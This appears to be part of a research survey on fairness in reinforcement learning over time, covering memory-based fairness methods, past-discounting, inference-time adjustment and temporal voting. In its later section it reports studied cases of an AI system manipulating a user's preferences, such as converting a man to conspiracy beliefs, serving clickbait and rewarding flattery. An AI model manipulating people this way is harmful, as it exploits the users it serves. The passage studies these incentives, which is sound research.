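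Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in simulations. In one simulation, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and a server gives it to one of five customers, who may or may not be at the counter. The reward favours equal totals. Their method, FairQCM, stores how many doughnuts each customer has had. After every real step, it also works out what the result would have been if those totals had been different, and learns from both the real and imagined cases. It shared the doughnuts more fairly than agents that stored the same totals but did not learn from imagined cases, and more fairly than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a simulated bank that had to balance loans between two groups while making a profit of at least 10%.

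Keeping a full record of what each person has received has drawbacks over a long deployment. The totals keep growing, so the agent faces situations it never saw in training. Equalising them can also penalise people for having arrived first. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh (2025), *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Alice is the only participant for ten steps before Bob joins. An agent that equalises totals then gives Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him.

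Kumar and Yeoh address this by multiplying each person's remembered total by a factor γₚ before adding the latest benefit. If γₚ is 0.9 and no step brings more than 1 unit, the remembered total cannot exceed 10. If Alice received 1 unit at each of her ten steps, her remembered total is 6.5, and Bob gets the next five units instead of the next ten. Kumar and Yeoh report that their agent learned fair policies with this kind of memory but failed with perfect memory as the task grew longer. The formula resembles Pitis's historical discounting, except that it reduces the weight of past benefits rather than past preferences.

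A developer may want to change the balance between parties after training. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy as it is and add a second network that adjusts its action probabilities. This network takes the current state and each party's accumulated reward as input, and favours whichever party is behind. For example, if the totals are 10 and 2, the next unit should go to the second party.

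Results varied by task. In a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the populations more balanced than any other agents did, including those trained for fairness from the start. In a task with four crops, the adjustment barely helped the neglected ones. With one common training algorithm, it raised the worst crop's score from 0.01 to 0.03, while an agent trained for fairness reached 52. With two other algorithms, even training for fairness left the worst crop's score near zero.

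Research on voting offers a different kind of guarantee. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the usual standard, proportionality, under which a group with x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) considers an assistant that plans a group's week, and gives an efficient way to find and check a proportional plan even when a group's members only partly agree. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) covers decisions that arrive one at a time, including those where models vote on behalf of people who may update their instructions. It shows that a rule can approach fairness over a long series of votes while giving voters no reason to lie.

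Taking turns works well for dinners, which are over by the next day, but less well when a decision pays off only if later decisions support it. Suppose Patience and Constantine decide on alternate days. On Monday, Patience turns down a small benefit so that the household can collect 15 units on Wednesday. On Tuesday, Constantine takes 10 units immediately instead, so Patience's decision achieves nothing, even though each has had a fair share of the decisions. The simulations of doughnuts, loans and crops avoid this difficulty by giving all parties the same discount factor.

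### When a system can change what people want

Refitting assumes that the new labels are independent evidence of what people want. But after people have lived with an assistant for years, their labels may partly reflect the assistant's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change, including through the system's actions.

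In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores every further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, its best policy is to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained on engagement have this kind of objective.

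Keeping the first objective removes that incentive, since the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. But if Bob already believes the theories when the developer measures his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him. If he later loses interest, it will try to revive that interest. Refitting may not help, because if Bob still believes the theories, he will ask for more.

Following a person's original preferences can also lead them into a life they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his later self rates each step as −10.

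People's patience might change in the same way. An assistant that pays for an outing every month may get its owners used to quick rewards, and the next refit would then record impatience that the assistant helped create. Klassen and colleagues add that a group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to make people more alike. Making Constantine and Patience equally impatient would end their disagreement about delay and all the reversals it causes, so a developer who counted reversals would see an improvement.

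Shortening the system's planning horizon may not solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, since the first step carries a penalty of 100. But it has a reason to serve clickbait, which pleases people now and reduces their trust later. A longer horizon gives it a reason to convert Bob and removes its reason to serve clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious is a Pareto condition applied to the different people that one person might become. It lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In the conspiracy example, the only option it allows is doing nothing. Their examples are small constructed problems with known reward functions, so they show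 that such incentives can arise but not how strong they are in practice.

### How far this applies to current training

Much of the theory does not apply directly to an ordinary chatbot, because a model that learns from scores for whole responses has no multi-year plan of its own for a later reward model to overturn. However, its users may have such plans. If a household asks for advice about its savings every year, and the developer replaces the model with one trained on new raters' labels, the effect on the household is the same as if the reward model had been refitted partway through its plan, even though nobody chose this.

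Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF most resembles judging a whole interaction by the person's view at the end of it, which can reward flattery and persuasion. Training a model over long simulated conversations against a fixed reward model would be closer to keeping the first objective. An AI agent that works for months could fit either description, depending on how its developer assigns rewards. Lambert, writing in September 2026, notes that best practice is not firmly established even for reward models and varies with the application.

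It is unclear over what horizon developers assign rewards to long-running agents, how often they refit their reward models, and whether any laboratory documents how it weights different raters or measures their time preferences. Without this information, nobody can tell how far the theory applies, or whether a particular deployed system is closer to the frozen household assistant or to the hotel that changes hands every year.

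The evidence for the remedies is also indirect. Pitis's two compromises rest on a worked example, and the experiments by Alamdari et al. and Siddique et al. used simulated parties with known rewards. A more direct test would be to fit a reward model to one cohort's labels about plans lasting several years, refit it to a second cohort's labels partway through, and record how many plans the agent abandons and which cohort is worse off as a result.
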